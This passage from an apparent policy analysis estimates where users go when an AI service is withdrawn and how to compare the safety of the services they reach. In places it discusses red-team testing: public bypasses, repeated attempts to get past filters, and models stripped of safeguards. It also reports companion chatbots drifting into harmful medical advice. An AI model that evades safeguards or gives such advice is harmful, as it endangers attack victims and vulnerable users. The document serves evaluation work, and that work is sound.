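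The study also looked at users who had publicly threatened to leave Reddit if their app closed. The number of them active each day fell by only 45%. They were angry and speaking in public, so their threats may have been less reliable than answers to a private survey. Still, a provider that asks its users where they would go after a withdrawal should expect many who say they would leave to stay.

### The cases side by side

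| Case | Design | Share displaced | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| US age checks, searches | Synthetic control using Google Trends | Pornhub searches down 51% | XVideos gained just under a third of the lost searches |
| US age checks, browsing | Difference-in-differences with a device panel | 41% of time on restricted sites, half of it moving and half stopping | XVideos and XNXX; the other 59% stayed, mostly through VPNs |
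| UK age checks | Traffic before and after | Pornhub's own count of UK visitors down 77%; true share unknown | Unchecked sites and VPNs, in unknown proportions |
| Reddit bans, 2015 | Affected users compared with similar ones | About 20% of accounts inactive | Other subreddits; unknown outside Reddit |
| r/The_Donald and r/Incels | Activity before and after the move | Activity fell; share of members who moved unknown | Their own websites |
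| Parler, 2021 | Difference-in-differences with a panel | No fall in total fringe activity | Other fringe networks |
| Facebook hate organisations | Audiences before and after six removals | Not measured across the web | Unknown outside Facebook |
| Twitter, 2021 | User panel before and after | About 70,000 accounts removed | Unknown outside Twitter |
| Reddit apps, 2023 | Same accounts before and after | 8–22% left Reddit | Probably the official app or website; some to Lemmy |

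The age-check cases resemble a national block of a chatbot because users suddenly lose a service for a safety reason and can easily reach free rivals that ignore the rule. The comparison is weaker for someone with a long history on a chatbot, because a pornography site holds little that a visitor would miss. It fails for a worldwide shutdown, such as the suspension of Fable 5, because a VPN cannot restore access. The people behind the 59% would then have to switch services or stop, and many would probably switch, since they had already gone to the trouble of evading a block.

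Parler's closure is a better guide than the communities that left Reddit to what happens when a regulator shuts one unfiltered chatbot and leaves several others running. Switching should be easier for chatbot users than it was for Parler's users, because they don't need their friends to move too. The communities that left Reddit are more like a role-play site whose members share characters, and such a group might rebuild its site around an open-weight model.

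Facebook and Twitter removed particular people and kept their services open to everyone else, as an AI provider does when it bans accounts for misuse. The results of those bans are therefore weak evidence about what happens when a service is withdrawn from everyone, including people who have done nothing wrong.

Reddit's app closures are most like the retirement of a model whose provider offers another in the same account, or a change of supplier that breaks an independent app. Reddit could keep most of the closed apps' users because the forums they came for were still there. People attached to GPT-4o lost what they came for even though ChatGPT stayed open, so a provider should expect to keep fewer such users when it offers a replacement model.

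## Checking whether the new service is less safe

It is easy to see whether a pornography site checks ages, but an AI service's safeguards are mostly hidden, and a service can be strict about one harm and lax about another. Ratings of whole companies help little. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which reviewers grade AI companies, gave failing grades to xAI in the US, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in Europe, which is a good reason not to judge a service by its country. But a company's grade covers matters such as governance and transparency, and it can't show how often a chatbot helps an attacker or fails to notice that a teenager is suicidal. The harm calculation needs the rate of one particular harm at each destination, and that has to be measured by testing each service.

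### Comparing two services step by step

1. Name the harm and who suffers it. Nobody can test whether a chatbot is "unsafe", but a tester can find out whether it helps someone break into a company's network, or whether it tells a 14-year-old who mentions suicide how to reach a person.
2. List the destinations that displaced users actually reach, starting with the largest diversion ratios. An open-weight model may need three entries: its developer's own service, other companies that host it, and copies that people run themselves.
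3. Give the old and new services the same requests, the same number of attempts and the same bypass methods, and grade the answers in the same way. Use the versions that the public gets. Outsiders have to test the old service before it closes.
4. Measure separately how good each model is at the harmful task when no safeguard gets in the way.
5. Turn the results into a range of harm rates, and run the harm calculation at both ends of the range.

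The second step can bring up services that few people think of as substitutes. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that emotional support from AI usually begins by accident, for example when someone asks for help with a tense email and starts complaining about a colleague. They cite company reports that about 3% of interactions with ChatGPT and Claude involve emotional support. The list for a companion or wellbeing app should therefore include general assistants, which many of Ash's former users turned to.

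The last step always involves judgement, because tests measure the rate of bad answers and the calculation needs the rate of harm. In the first worked example, the withdrawn service caused 2 harms per 100,000 users a month, and 15% of its use moved to a less-safeguarded service that caused 10. Suppose tests could only place the less-safeguarded service's rate somewhere between 4 and 20. The 60% of use that moved to the comparable rival already accounts for 1.2 harms, so the less-safeguarded service can add only 0.8 before the total passes 2. The break-even share is therefore 20% if that service's rate is 4, and 4% if its rate is 20, so the 15% could be tolerable or far too much, even if the count of who moved were exact.

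Analysts will often have to run the safety tests themselves. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of the models, and nine of those had results by launch day. The companies may have run other tests privately.

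### Weighing safeguards against ability

A model that refuses nothing isn't necessarily the more dangerous one, because it may not be good enough to help. For a single attempt at misuse:

**chance of harm = chance that the model helps × chance that its help is good enough**

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows why both factors matter. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattack tasks, including ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 real flaws in part of the Chrome browser and scores how far it gets in exploiting them. The most capable closed models reached the most serious outcome, running any code on the target, for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 never reached it. The two institutes had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure this, so an ordinary customer would have to get past those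 first.

Suppose those safeguards let through one attempt in 100 (an invented figure). An attacker using the closed model would then succeed about 0.5% of the time, compared with 0% for Kimi K3, so moving to Kimi K3 would reduce the danger. For an easier attack that the closed model manages 90% of the time without safeguards and Kimi K3 manages 60% of the time, the success rates would be 0.9% and 60%, and the same move would greatly increase the danger. Even the first result is uncertain, because Kimi K3's 0 out of 41 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%, far above 0.5%.

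Attackers can also try again. If safeguards let 5% of attempts through at random, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. The provider of a hosted service may notice the attempts and close the account before then, but a person running a model at home can keep trying.

Price matters for the same reason. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. One Claude run therefore costs as much as about 70 DeepSeek runs, though repeated runs don't help with a step the model can't do at all.

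Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for judging how serious a safeguard bypass is. The criteria would be how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find. An analyst could score a service that users move to on the same four criteria, using the withdrawn service as the baseline for the first. Anthropic has an interest in a scale that gives the bypass reported in June a low score, but the criteria make sense for any company's model.

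### Tests of open-weight models

Most public tests of likely destinations are of open-weight models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the best one to copy because it measured the model's safeguards and abilities separately. The most recent is the *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) by Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation. DeepSeek commissioned it, but Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek could not change the findings.

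| Tester | Model | How well safeguards held | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, September 2025 | DeepSeek's most secure model at the time | Answered 94% of openly malicious requests after a common bypass, against 8% for US models | Behind US models |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Occasional refusals, which repeated attempts overcame | On short cyber tasks, level with a closed model released five months earlier |
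| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but none of ten tasks in building attacks | 21% on ExploitBench, against 38% for Opus 4.8 and 41% for GPT-5.5 |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Did not prevent offensive cyber work | Step 17 of 32 in a simulated network attack, against 28.5 for the best US models |
| Concordia AI, November 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | Safety scores fell by 40 to 65 points out of 100 under attacks that adapted to the model | Below the best open-weight models in all five areas of risk |

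CAISI ran two kinds of cyberattack test on GLM-5.2. In the first, it sent the model 30 single messages, each with a clearly malicious purpose, then repeated them with whichever of 30 public bypasses worked best. GLM-5.2 refused most of them both times, and the bypasses tended to make its answers less detailed. In the second, CAISI gave it attack-building tasks with up to 300 messages each and no openly malicious wording, and it never refused. An analyst who saw only the first result would have thought the model fairly well protected.

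The difference in wording may also explain a result that looks much worse. In tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or sensitive biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. These refusals are good evidence about Claude's safeguards but not about its ability, which is why CAISI turned off the outer safeguards of American models when it measured their abilities.

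In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the US models, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI graded whether the model complied and how much detail it gave. It did not check whether the answers were correct, so a model that gives confident wrong answers would look more dangerous on this test than it is.

These results also go out of date quickly. An analyst who applied the 94% from 2025 to every Chinese model in 2026 would have overstated the danger of GLM-5.2 for openly malicious requests. Concordia AI found DeepSeek's model substantially safer than its April predecessor. Models' abilities change too. In AISI's simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 reached about step 11 of 32, while Kimi K3, released a month later, averaged step 17 and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. None of the five tests covers Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight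 model in December 2026.

### The same model on different hosts

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers without extra filters, but it tested the American models' safeguards with their public classifiers switched on. The comparison is fair for someone who runs GLM-5.2 at home, but CAISI warns that results could differ on Zhipu's own service or another host.

To measure how much a host can change a model's safety, Concordia AI tested DeepSeek's model with and without additional guardrails. The guardrails raised its resistance to attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points out of 100, with the largest gain in biology. With them, the model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. Two people who "moved to DeepSeek" may therefore have very different safeguards depending on the host, so an analyst has to test the host that displaced users chose.

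Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek now makes the same distinction, assessing its hosted service and its downloadable weights as separate channels. Before it publishes a model's weights, the company tests the model without the filters that protect the hosted version. Liu adds that it remains to be seen whether companies will keep such voluntary promises when they conflict with commercial interests.

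Other developers have delayed the release of their models. Zhipu published the weights of its newer model, GLM-5.3, only after vetted security partners had evaluated it for two weeks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. During those two weeks, Zhipu could still have changed or withdrawn the model.

The least safeguarded destination may be an altered copy of an open-weight model. CAISI did not test versions of GLM-5.2 with their refusals removed, so it describes its results as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse the model. Such models are easy to find. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted about 7,000 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face that people had deliberately modified to remove their safeguards.

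### Chatbots for people in distress

Tests by Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates technology for families, found that the mental health chatbots anyone can download do not protect a distressed person better than general assistants do. Many people assume that a chatbot built for mental health offers better protection, and Slingshot's argument about Ash depends on that assumption.

Between January and April 2026, Common Sense Media researchers posed as children aged 8 to 15 and had more than 3,100 exchanges with five wellbeing products. The conversations covered 13 conditions, including eating disorders, psychosis and suicidal thoughts, and psychiatrists from Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab reviewed the transcripts. Two of the products left the app stores before testing ended, so only three received scores. Common Sense Media had rated general assistants for the same use in November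 2025.

| Service | Who can use it | Risk for teenagers seeking mental health support |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI | Anyone | Unacceptable |
| Wysa | Anyone, with a nominal minimum age of 13 | Unacceptable |
| Alongside | Pupils whose school provides it | Low |
| Sonar | Mainly pupils whose school provides it | Minimal |

Wysa offered breathing exercises to a tester who described making themselves vomit, and it congratulated a tester on losing weight after they had shown several signs of an eating disorder. When a tester expressed a wish to die or self-harm, the app began a set of crisis questions, but it ended them without checking further if the tester chose the answer "You misunderstood".

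The two school products, Alongside and Sonar, did better because a person could step in. In simulated crises, someone phoned the child's guardian within 15 minutes of the first warning sign. At Sonar, a trained member of staff sends every message a pupil receives, though software may suggest the wording. However, Alongside's software labelled one disclosure of suicidal thoughts as no risk. A teenager who loses a companion app can't simply sign up for either product, so the safest alternatives are closed to most displaced users.

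These ratings are coarse, so Wysa and ChatGPT could share the worst label even if one were considerably worse than the other. The researchers also tested them months apart. They did not test Ash, which Slingshot built for adults. The tests therefore undermine the general assumption but don't show whether Ash's former users were safer with Ash or with ChatGPT.

Companion services can fail in long conversations in ways that short tests miss. In *No license required*, Hengesbach and Winters (2026) held long conversations with five popular "therapist" and "psychiatrist" characters on Character.AI. At first the characters discouraged the test user from suddenly stopping antidepressants. As the conversations went on, two characters drew up personal plans for coming off the drugs, and one encouraged the user to ignore a doctor's advice. Hengesbach and Winters work for the US PIRG Education Fund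 and the Consumer Federation of America, which want stricter rules for chatbots.

A single-message test, like CAISI's 30 cyber requests, would probably have recorded only the early answers and passed all five characters. Comparisons of services for distressed users should use conversations as long as the ones those users have. Five conversations on one platform aren't enough to estimate a failure rate, though, and Hengesbach and Winters did not test a rival service with the same user.

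Some possible harms take weeks to appear, so a test of crisis answers would not detect them. Shi and colleagues describe a study of 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. Among those assigned to discuss personal matters, preference for talking to a human about personal issues fell by 10.3%, and preference for an AI rose by 11.6%. People who discussed impersonal topics hardly changed. These are stated preferences, which may not match what people do, but a regulator who wants to protect human contact should know that an ordinary assistant can shift them.

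### What users lose by moving at all

Some protection disappears with any change of service, even if the new one does equally well in tests.

The first loss is the old provider's record of the user. Months of conversations may show that a person was recently in crisis, while the new provider sees only a new account. Common Sense Media found this problem even within single apps, which treated a new chat as a fresh start after a tester had disclosed suicidal thoughts. An attacker whose account the old provider was about to close also gets a clean record.

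Information about age is lost in the same way. None of the consumer wellbeing apps that Common Sense Media tested enforced its age limit, and Wysa requires no login and doesn't collect users' ages. If a 14-year-old's previous service had worked out that they were a child, the new one may still treat them as an adult by default.

Moving can also expose private information. All five characters that Hengesbach and Winters tested promised to keep conversations confidential, although Character.AI's terms allow it to share users' data with third parties. People who rebuild a companion by copying in their old conversations give a second company their whole history at once, unless they run the new model at home.

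But a model run at home has no provider to receive complaints. If someone uses it to make a sexual deepfake, the victim can't ask a company to close the account or preserve the evidence, and a worried parent has no company to contact.

An analyst can allow for these losses by raising a destination's harm rate above the rate estimated from the tests. Part of the increase should be temporary, since a new provider that monitors its service will gradually build up its own record.

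### When the new service is as safe or safer

The move from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 is the clearest case where displaced users probably did not end up with a less safe service. Opus 4.8 had looser filters but was less capable, and for cyberattacks the lower capability probably mattered more. When Fable 5's classifiers blocked a request, Opus 4.8 answered it instead, so the user got the same help as any Opus 4.8 user. If the classifiers missed a dangerous request, the user got an answer from a stronger model.

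A person with only Opus 4.8 was therefore hardly ever better able to attack someone than a person with Fable 5, except through requests that Fable 5 was trained to refuse and Opus 4.8 would have answered. The safety gained from the move depends on how often Fable 5's safeguards failed. If they were as strong as Anthropic maintains, the gain was small.

Falling back a generation can greatly reduce the capability available to users. In CAISI's testing on ExploitBench, Opus 4.8 scored 38%, while Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model from a few months earlier that was never open to the general public, scored 57%. Offering an older model as the fallback may therefore lower the risk from a provider's most dangerous users, even if some of them switch to it.

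Users can also end up with better safeguards when the withdrawn service had poor ones. Someone who loses an unfiltered copy of DeepSeek and switches to DeepSeek's own guarded service gains protection. People who lost Grok in Malaysia or Indonesia probably moved to companies with better overall grades than xAI's. However, only testing those companies' tools with image requests could show whether they were less likely to make sexual deepfakes.

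A teenager who lost Wysa and turned to ChatGPT would have moved between two services that Common Sense Media rates as equally unacceptable. On that evidence, an analyst should assume the same harm rate for both and count only the losses that come with any switch between services. The analyst should look for a more precise comparison of their safety before attributing any further harm to the withdrawal.

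## How long switching lasts

The total effect of a temporary withdrawal depends on how many users stay with the new service long after the old one returns. An afternoon on a chatbot with weak safeguards adds very little harm, but a user who stays there may add harm every month for years.

### Retention as a curve

Retention is the share of displaced users who are still at the new service after a stated time. People leave gradually, so a single retention figure means little without that time.

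| Time since the chatbot reopened | Switchers still at the rival | Share of all the original users |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 100% | 20% |
| One week | 50% | 10% |
| One month | 25% | 5% |
| Six months | 10% | 2% |

The last column is a simple product:

**share of original users still gone = share who switched × retention**

If a chatbot loses 20% of its users on the first day and 10% of those users are still gone six months later, the remaining loss is 20% × 10%, or 2% of its original users. A reporter's estimate of the loss would therefore depend heavily on when they counted.

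The analyst also has to decide what counts as "still at the rival", because some people may return to the old chatbot but keep sending the rival a few messages. Low retention is normal for any new service. Seckin, Silva and colleagues (2025) note in *The Rise of Bluesky* that most people who sign up for a social platform look around briefly and never return.

How quickly users return can determine whether a withdrawal reduces harm overall. In the earlier example, a one-month closure avoided 23 harms, and the people who stayed at the less-safeguarded service cancelled that gain after a little over nine months, assuming none of them ever left. If half of those remaining went back every three months, they would never add more than about 11 harms in total. They would cancel the gain only if it took more than about six months for half of them to leave.

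### Why some people stay

When a service reopens, users' saved conversations, contacts and routines are usually still there, so most have good reasons to go back. A short interruption has a lasting effect only if something changes in the meantime. Users may come to prefer the new service, get used to it, or move their data and friends there. They may also never get round to switching back.

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, separated some of these reasons in an experiment with 2,354 American desktop computer users, 96% of whom had used Google for most of their searches before it began. A browser extension recorded their searches until two months after the first survey.

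The researchers asked one randomly chosen group to pick a search engine, and only 1.2% of its Google users picked Microsoft's Bing. They offered another group money, in most cases $10, to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% of the Google users offered $10 accepted. After the two weeks, participants had to choose again without payment, and 33% of those who had switched kept Bing. So about 19 of every 100 Google users offered $10 stayed with Bing, compared with about one in 100 who chose it in the first group. Two-thirds of those who kept Bing said it was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it.

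A third group received $10 to make Bing their default for only two days, and then heard nothing more about it. Of the Google users in this group, 81% accepted. Of those who accepted, 66% still used Bing after one week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. Among those who still used Bing, 38% said they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten to change back or were too lazy to.

Two weeks after the start, retention was 33% among people who had to choose again and 60% among those nobody had prompted. The comparison is rough because more people accepted the two-day offer, but it suggests that a good deal of retention comes from inattention. Inattention may also partly explain why Fable 5 regained only part of its earlier share in Hua's study, since developers who had set their tools to Opus 4.8 had to change the setting back.

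The experiment is strong evidence about search engines, but it probably overstates how many people would stay with a replacement after a service is withdrawn. Everyone who switched in the experiment had agreed to do so for money, whereas people who lose a service may be waiting for it to return. The participants were paid survey takers, and people who change search engines leave behind no friends and few personal records. Three of the researchers had worked at Microsoft, and a fourth had consulted for Google in litigation.

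### Hours: the Meta outage of October 2021

On 4 October 2021 a faulty command during routine maintenance cut Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp off from the internet for about six hours. VPNs could not restore access, and users' friends lost access at the same time, so the outage resembled a worldwide shutdown more closely than any experiment on volunteers does.

Valet and Dominik Rehse studied the Meta outage in a chapter of *User Behavior in Digital Markets* (Valet, 2026), using software that tracked the devices of 11,864 people in the US and 2,420 in Spain. All of them used Meta's services, so there was no unaffected comparison group. Instead, they compared each person's behaviour with their own at the same times of day and on the same weekdays, over the four weeks before the outage and the week after it.

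Spanish users moved about 63% of the time they lost on Meta's services to other apps and websites. Americans moved none on balance, and their total time on their devices fell by 1.3 minutes for every minute they lost on Meta's services. For Americans, each lost minute added about 0.07 minutes on other social media and 0.06 on other messaging apps, but cuts elsewhere outweighed these gains. Valet suggests that notifications from Meta's apps bring people to their phones, where they then open other things.

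Americans also reacted slowly. In the first three hours they used other services less, and in the last three they spent about 0.4 of every lost minute on other large services. They may have been waiting for Meta to return or looking for an alternative, but the study can't distinguish between the two. People in Spain switched immediately.

Nearly all the switching came from multi-homing users. Americans who had used another social network in the previous four weeks spent 0.078 more minutes on such networks for each minute lost, compared with 0.005 for those who had not. The gap was wider in Spain.

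To test whether the outage had lasting effects, Valet divided users into thirds by the share of device time they had spent on Meta's services beforehand. Over the next four weeks, the heaviest users' share fell relative to the lightest users' by 2.6 percentage points in the US and 2.9 in Spain. The gap grew every week, from about 1.4 points to more than 3.9. Heavy American users spent a larger share of their time on other social media, mostly TikTok and Snapchat, but that increase equaled less than a fifth of the gap.

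These figures don't measure how many people left. Part of the gap arose because Meta's share of the lightest users' time rose, by 0.6 percentage points in the US and 1.2 in Spain. Averaged over all three groups, Meta's share fell by only about 0.3 points in the US and 0.1 in Spain.

Even without an outage, heavy users would cut back and light users would do more if some of them had just had an unusually busy or quiet month. Valet tested this by sorting people on their use in two of the four earlier weeks and measuring change from the other two, and the main result held. This should remove the effect of short spells of heavy use, but not of spells that last for months. The day after the outage, the whistleblower Frances Haugen testified to the US Senate about Facebook's practices. Valet doubts that her testimony was the main cause, because the gap was similar in Spain.

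The movement during the six hours is well established. There is weaker evidence that it changed heavy users' habits for a month, and no sign that Meta lost a large part of its audience.

### Days: a strike and a shutdown

A London Underground strike in February 2014 closed 171 of the network's 270 stations for at least part of two days. *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2015) used travel-card records to follow 18,113 regular morning commuters before, during and after the strike. It also looked at 6,946 people who had made exactly the same journey on every working day before the strike. A week after service returned to normal, the share travelling by a different route was about five percentage points higher among those who had changed route during the strike than among those who had not.

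The paper attributes these lasting changes to missing information. The Underground map distorts distances, and commuters who lived in areas where it distorts them more were generally more likely to change their route for good. There is weaker evidence that the same was true of people on slow lines. The strike forced commuters to try routes they could have tried at any time, and a few found a better one.

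The five-point figure is the highest of several estimates, the lowest of which is 1.2 points. It comes from sorting people by whether they changed route during the strike, which would include anyone who happened to change jobs that week. Sorting them by whether their own station closed gives 2.6 points, but misses people who changed trains at a closed station. On any of these estimates, the great majority went back to their old routes. The records end the day after the final measurement, so nobody knows how many of the new routes lasted a month.

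TikTok's shutdown in the US was shorter but much more public. A law required its Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or face a ban. The service shut down late on 18 January 2025 and began to return after 14 hours. Tomé (2025), in *The fall and rise of TikTok (traffic)*, used data from the internet company Cloudflare on the requests that devices make to find a website's address. Requests for TikTok and related services fell by as much as 85%, but by 21 January they were only 7% below the previous week's level.

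Because users knew about the TikTok ban in advance, many moved early. RedNote, the Chinese social app also called Xiaohongshu, became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store before the shutdown, according to DFRLab's *What the TikTok ban and Xiaohongshu’s brief popularity reveal about US-China relations* (2025).

Estimates of how quickly the newcomers left differ:

- TechNode's *Xiaohongshu’s US user base plummets amid TikTok ban suspension* (2025) reports Similarweb data in which RedNote's daily US users fell by more than half from their peak within days of TikTok's return. In the same report, Sensor Tower's estimate is a fall of 17%, but it compares an average over three days with the previous week's average.
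- TikTok was missing from the app stores until 13 February. In the five days after it reappeared there, RedNote's downloads fell by 91%, yet its daily users were still about a quarter above their level before TikTok's removal, according to The Star's *Rednote fades as TikTok doubles downloads on return to iPhones* (2025).
- Feng, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Refugees of the Digital Space*, identified 1,299 American users among people who had posted on RedNote about being "TikTok refugees" or about the ban. The group's posts fell from 2,106 on 19 January to 64 on 4 April, a drop of 97%.

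The figures start from different baselines, so they can all be right. RedNote kept a modest gain over its small earlier American audience, while most people who had announced their arrival stopped posting. Some of them may have kept reading, which can't be seen from posts.

TikTok's daily American users fell from 92 million to about 88 million in early 2026, after a change of ownership, but soon recovered. EMARKETER's *TikTok user activity bounces back following errors and uninstalls* reports that UpScrolled, a small rival, peaked at 138,500 daily users. Even if all of them had come from TikTok, they would account for about 3.5% of its loss.

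### Weeks and months: national blocks of X, Twitter and TikTok

Brazil blocked X, formerly Twitter, from 30 August to 8 October 2024, after a dispute between Elon Musk and a Supreme Court judge. The judge also set a fine of about $9,000 a day for using a VPN to get around the block. Users mostly went to Meta's Threads and Bluesky, a smaller network similar to X, according to PBS's *Brazilians turn to new digital outlets after ban of Musk's X* (2024).

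The number who moved is uncertain. *Millions of new users flock to Bluesky* (Meyer, 2024) reported 2 million new Bluesky accounts within days, equal to about a tenth of X's Brazilian users. Seckin and colleagues, using Bluesky's public records, found nearly half a million new accounts shortly after the block, most of them using Portuguese. By these figures, about 2.5% to 10% of X's Brazilian users opened a Bluesky account. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for Threads.

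Activity among people who joined Bluesky during the block of X rose suddenly and then faded, and Seckin and colleagues conclude that most "likely left Bluesky and returned to X". They could see that people became less active on Bluesky, but not what those people did on X. FGV Comunicação Rio's *Após queda no volume de postagens, debate político no X retoma* counted about 82,000 active users on X during the block, despite the fines, and found that by December the volume of political posts was back to its earlier level. Returning users could explain that recovery, but so could other people posting more.

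People who joined Bluesky after the US election that November stayed active for longer than the Brazilians did. They had moved by choice, and whatever they disliked about X was presumably still there a month later. The Brazilians' reason for moving disappeared when the block ended.

*Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration (2025)* examined academics outside Brazil, who could still use X during Brazil's block. Those who followed, or were followed by, more Brazilian academics were more likely to leave X for another platform after the block began. A national block can therefore displace people in countries it doesn't cover, which would make those countries a poor comparison group.

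Longer blocks have not reliably kept users on alternative services for longer. Nigeria banned Twitter from June 2021 to January 2022, and some Nigerians joined Koo, an Indian competitor. *How Language, Culture, and Geography shape Online Dialogue* (2024) found that most of them soon left Koo, and attributes this to popular resistance to the ban. VPN use had spread quickly, so many people never had to give up Twitter. The pattern was similar in Nepal, where a ban on TikTok ended in August 2024. Khatiwada, Ciuba and colleagues (2025), in *Regulating Social Media*, surveyed 108 TikTok users that month and found that many had looked for other platforms, while dedicated users had kept using TikTok. The survey recruited TikTok users, so it probably missed most people who had left for good.

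### When there is no way back

Users in Brazil and Nigeria were eventually able to return. India's 2020 ban on TikTok had no end date, so return rates after shorter blocks are a poor guide to its effects.

The best retention curves for people who could not return to their original platform come from Gettr, a social network popular with the American right. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media (2023)* compared Gettr users banned from Twitter with matched Gettr users. The banned users stayed on Gettr longer, whichever month they had joined.

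How long ordinary users stayed varied greatly with why they had joined. Half of those who registered in July 2021 had gone idle after 216 days, compared with 68 days for those who registered in January 2022. Many in the later group had followed the podcaster Joe Rogan, who opened an account on 2 January and quit ten days later after criticising the platform. Many existing users also left then, but the banned users who had joined in July did not leave any faster.

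Being unable to return probably explains some of this loyalty. The rest may be because the people Twitter banned were more committed to the politics they found on Gettr. People also don't always stay where they first land after a permanent closure. Reddit's independent apps never came back, but Lemmy's new audience soon shrank, probably because Reddit itself was still open.

Whether the one-month closure reduces harm overall depends on which of the two Gettr curves is used. If the people who stayed at the less-safeguarded service left at a steady rate, with half gone after 68 days, they would add about 8 harms in total, compared with the 23 avoided. If half were gone after 216 days, they would add nearly 26, and the gain would disappear after about two years.

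### Conditions that go with lasting moves

Some of these findings concern who moves and others who stays, and it is easy to use one as evidence for the other.

| Condition | Where it appeared | How firm the finding is |
|---|---|---|
| People discover that they prefer the new service | Bing experiment, Underground strike | Strong for search engines, because of random assignment; fair for commuting, and only for the first week |
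| Nothing prompts them to change back | Two-day Bing trial | Strong that many stayed; weaker on the reason, which rests on their own answers |
| They already use the new service | Meta outage | Strong for moving within hours; not tested for staying |
| Their contacts move too | Brazil's block of X | Fair for moving; not tested for staying |
| They can't return | People banned from Twitter | Fair, but banned people are unusual |
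| Their reason for leaving outlasts the interruption | Bluesky after the US election | Weak, because the groups differed in other ways |
| The interruption is long | Aridor's app blocks, Nigeria's Twitter ban | Weak; two weeks had more effect than one, but many months of a leaky ban had little |

None of these cases involves a service that remembers what its users have told it. If an assistant reopens with two years of someone's conversations intact, that person should be more likely to return to it than to a search engine. The effect would probably be weaker if the person had copied the conversations to another service, as some users of AI companions do. Both effects are plausible, but neither has been measured.

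People may learn less from losing a chatbot if they already know the alternatives. The London strike was the first major disruption there in more than three years, and the Google users knew little about Bing, so people in both cases had more to learn. Someone who already uses three chatbots will find it easy to move but, because they know the others, may have little reason to stay with the replacement.

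### Outages of AI services

AI services fail often enough to provide many small tests of how long switching lasts. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) records 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers in 2025 and 2026. The 17 companies that make the underlying models had 709 disruptions that lasted between an hour and a day and affected services developers use. That is roughly two a month per company, so regular users have probably already had several chances to try a rival.

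Wu measured how the outages affected programmers who write automated trading software for Ethereum, a blockchain (public ledger) that records each new trading program and the account that released it. On the day of an eight-hour disruption, the number of accounts releasing a new private trading program fell to 67% of its normal level. It was still at 66% two days later and rebounded on the third day. Programs already running kept trading as usual, and releases of software unrelated to trading did not change.

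Wu's explanation is that a program takes days to write and test, so an interruption at any stage delays its release. The rebound suggests that most of the lost work was only postponed. The study cannot show whether anyone used a rival, because the blockchain doesn't record which AI service a programmer uses. If everyone had switched at once to an equally good tool, releases should hardly have fallen, so at least some people seem to have waited or worked more slowly. The rest may have moved to a rival for the day, and some may have stayed there.

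There seems to be no published study that follows chatbot users to other services during an outage and checks which services they use a month later. A researcher could do this by applying the outage start and end times in Wu's registry to a device panel like the one Valet used for the Meta outage. The best outages to study would be those that affected a single company. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all down at the same time (Schoon, 2026, *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages*), so even people with accounts at all three had to wait or find a fourth service.

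## Planning a withdrawal that displaces fewer users

Unlike an outage, a deliberate withdrawal can be planned, and how a provider or regulator carries it out affects where users go. It is best to decide first whether the whole service has to close, because a narrower step may make the later decisions unnecessary.

### Whether a narrower step would do

If a provider withdraws only one feature, or blocks only one group of users or one kind of request, everyone else has little reason to leave. The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in July was a narrow measure of this kind. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the US think tank ITIF, Ambrose (2026) prefers narrow measures for minors too, including parental controls, rules for conversations about suicide, and an optional setting on a child's device that tells apps the user is underage.

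A small technical change can have a large effect on users. Do and colleagues listed five restrictions on what users could say to a companion, and judged that all of them took away something the relationship relied on, although the services stayed open. They judged that the two removals of an iPhone app did not.

Narrower restrictions also displace users. Before Character.AI closed open-ended chat to under-18s, it had filtered the characters they could use, reduced romantic conversations and added reminders of time spent. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said the company had already lost much of its under-18 audience because of these changes, according to BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*. Planners should therefore estimate diversion ratios for the narrower restrictions as well as the full closure.

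Narrow steps work best when the harm comes from a feature the provider can separate from the rest of the service, such as image editing. They are less suitable for harms that come from long use of the whole service, such as emotional dependence.

### Immediate or announced

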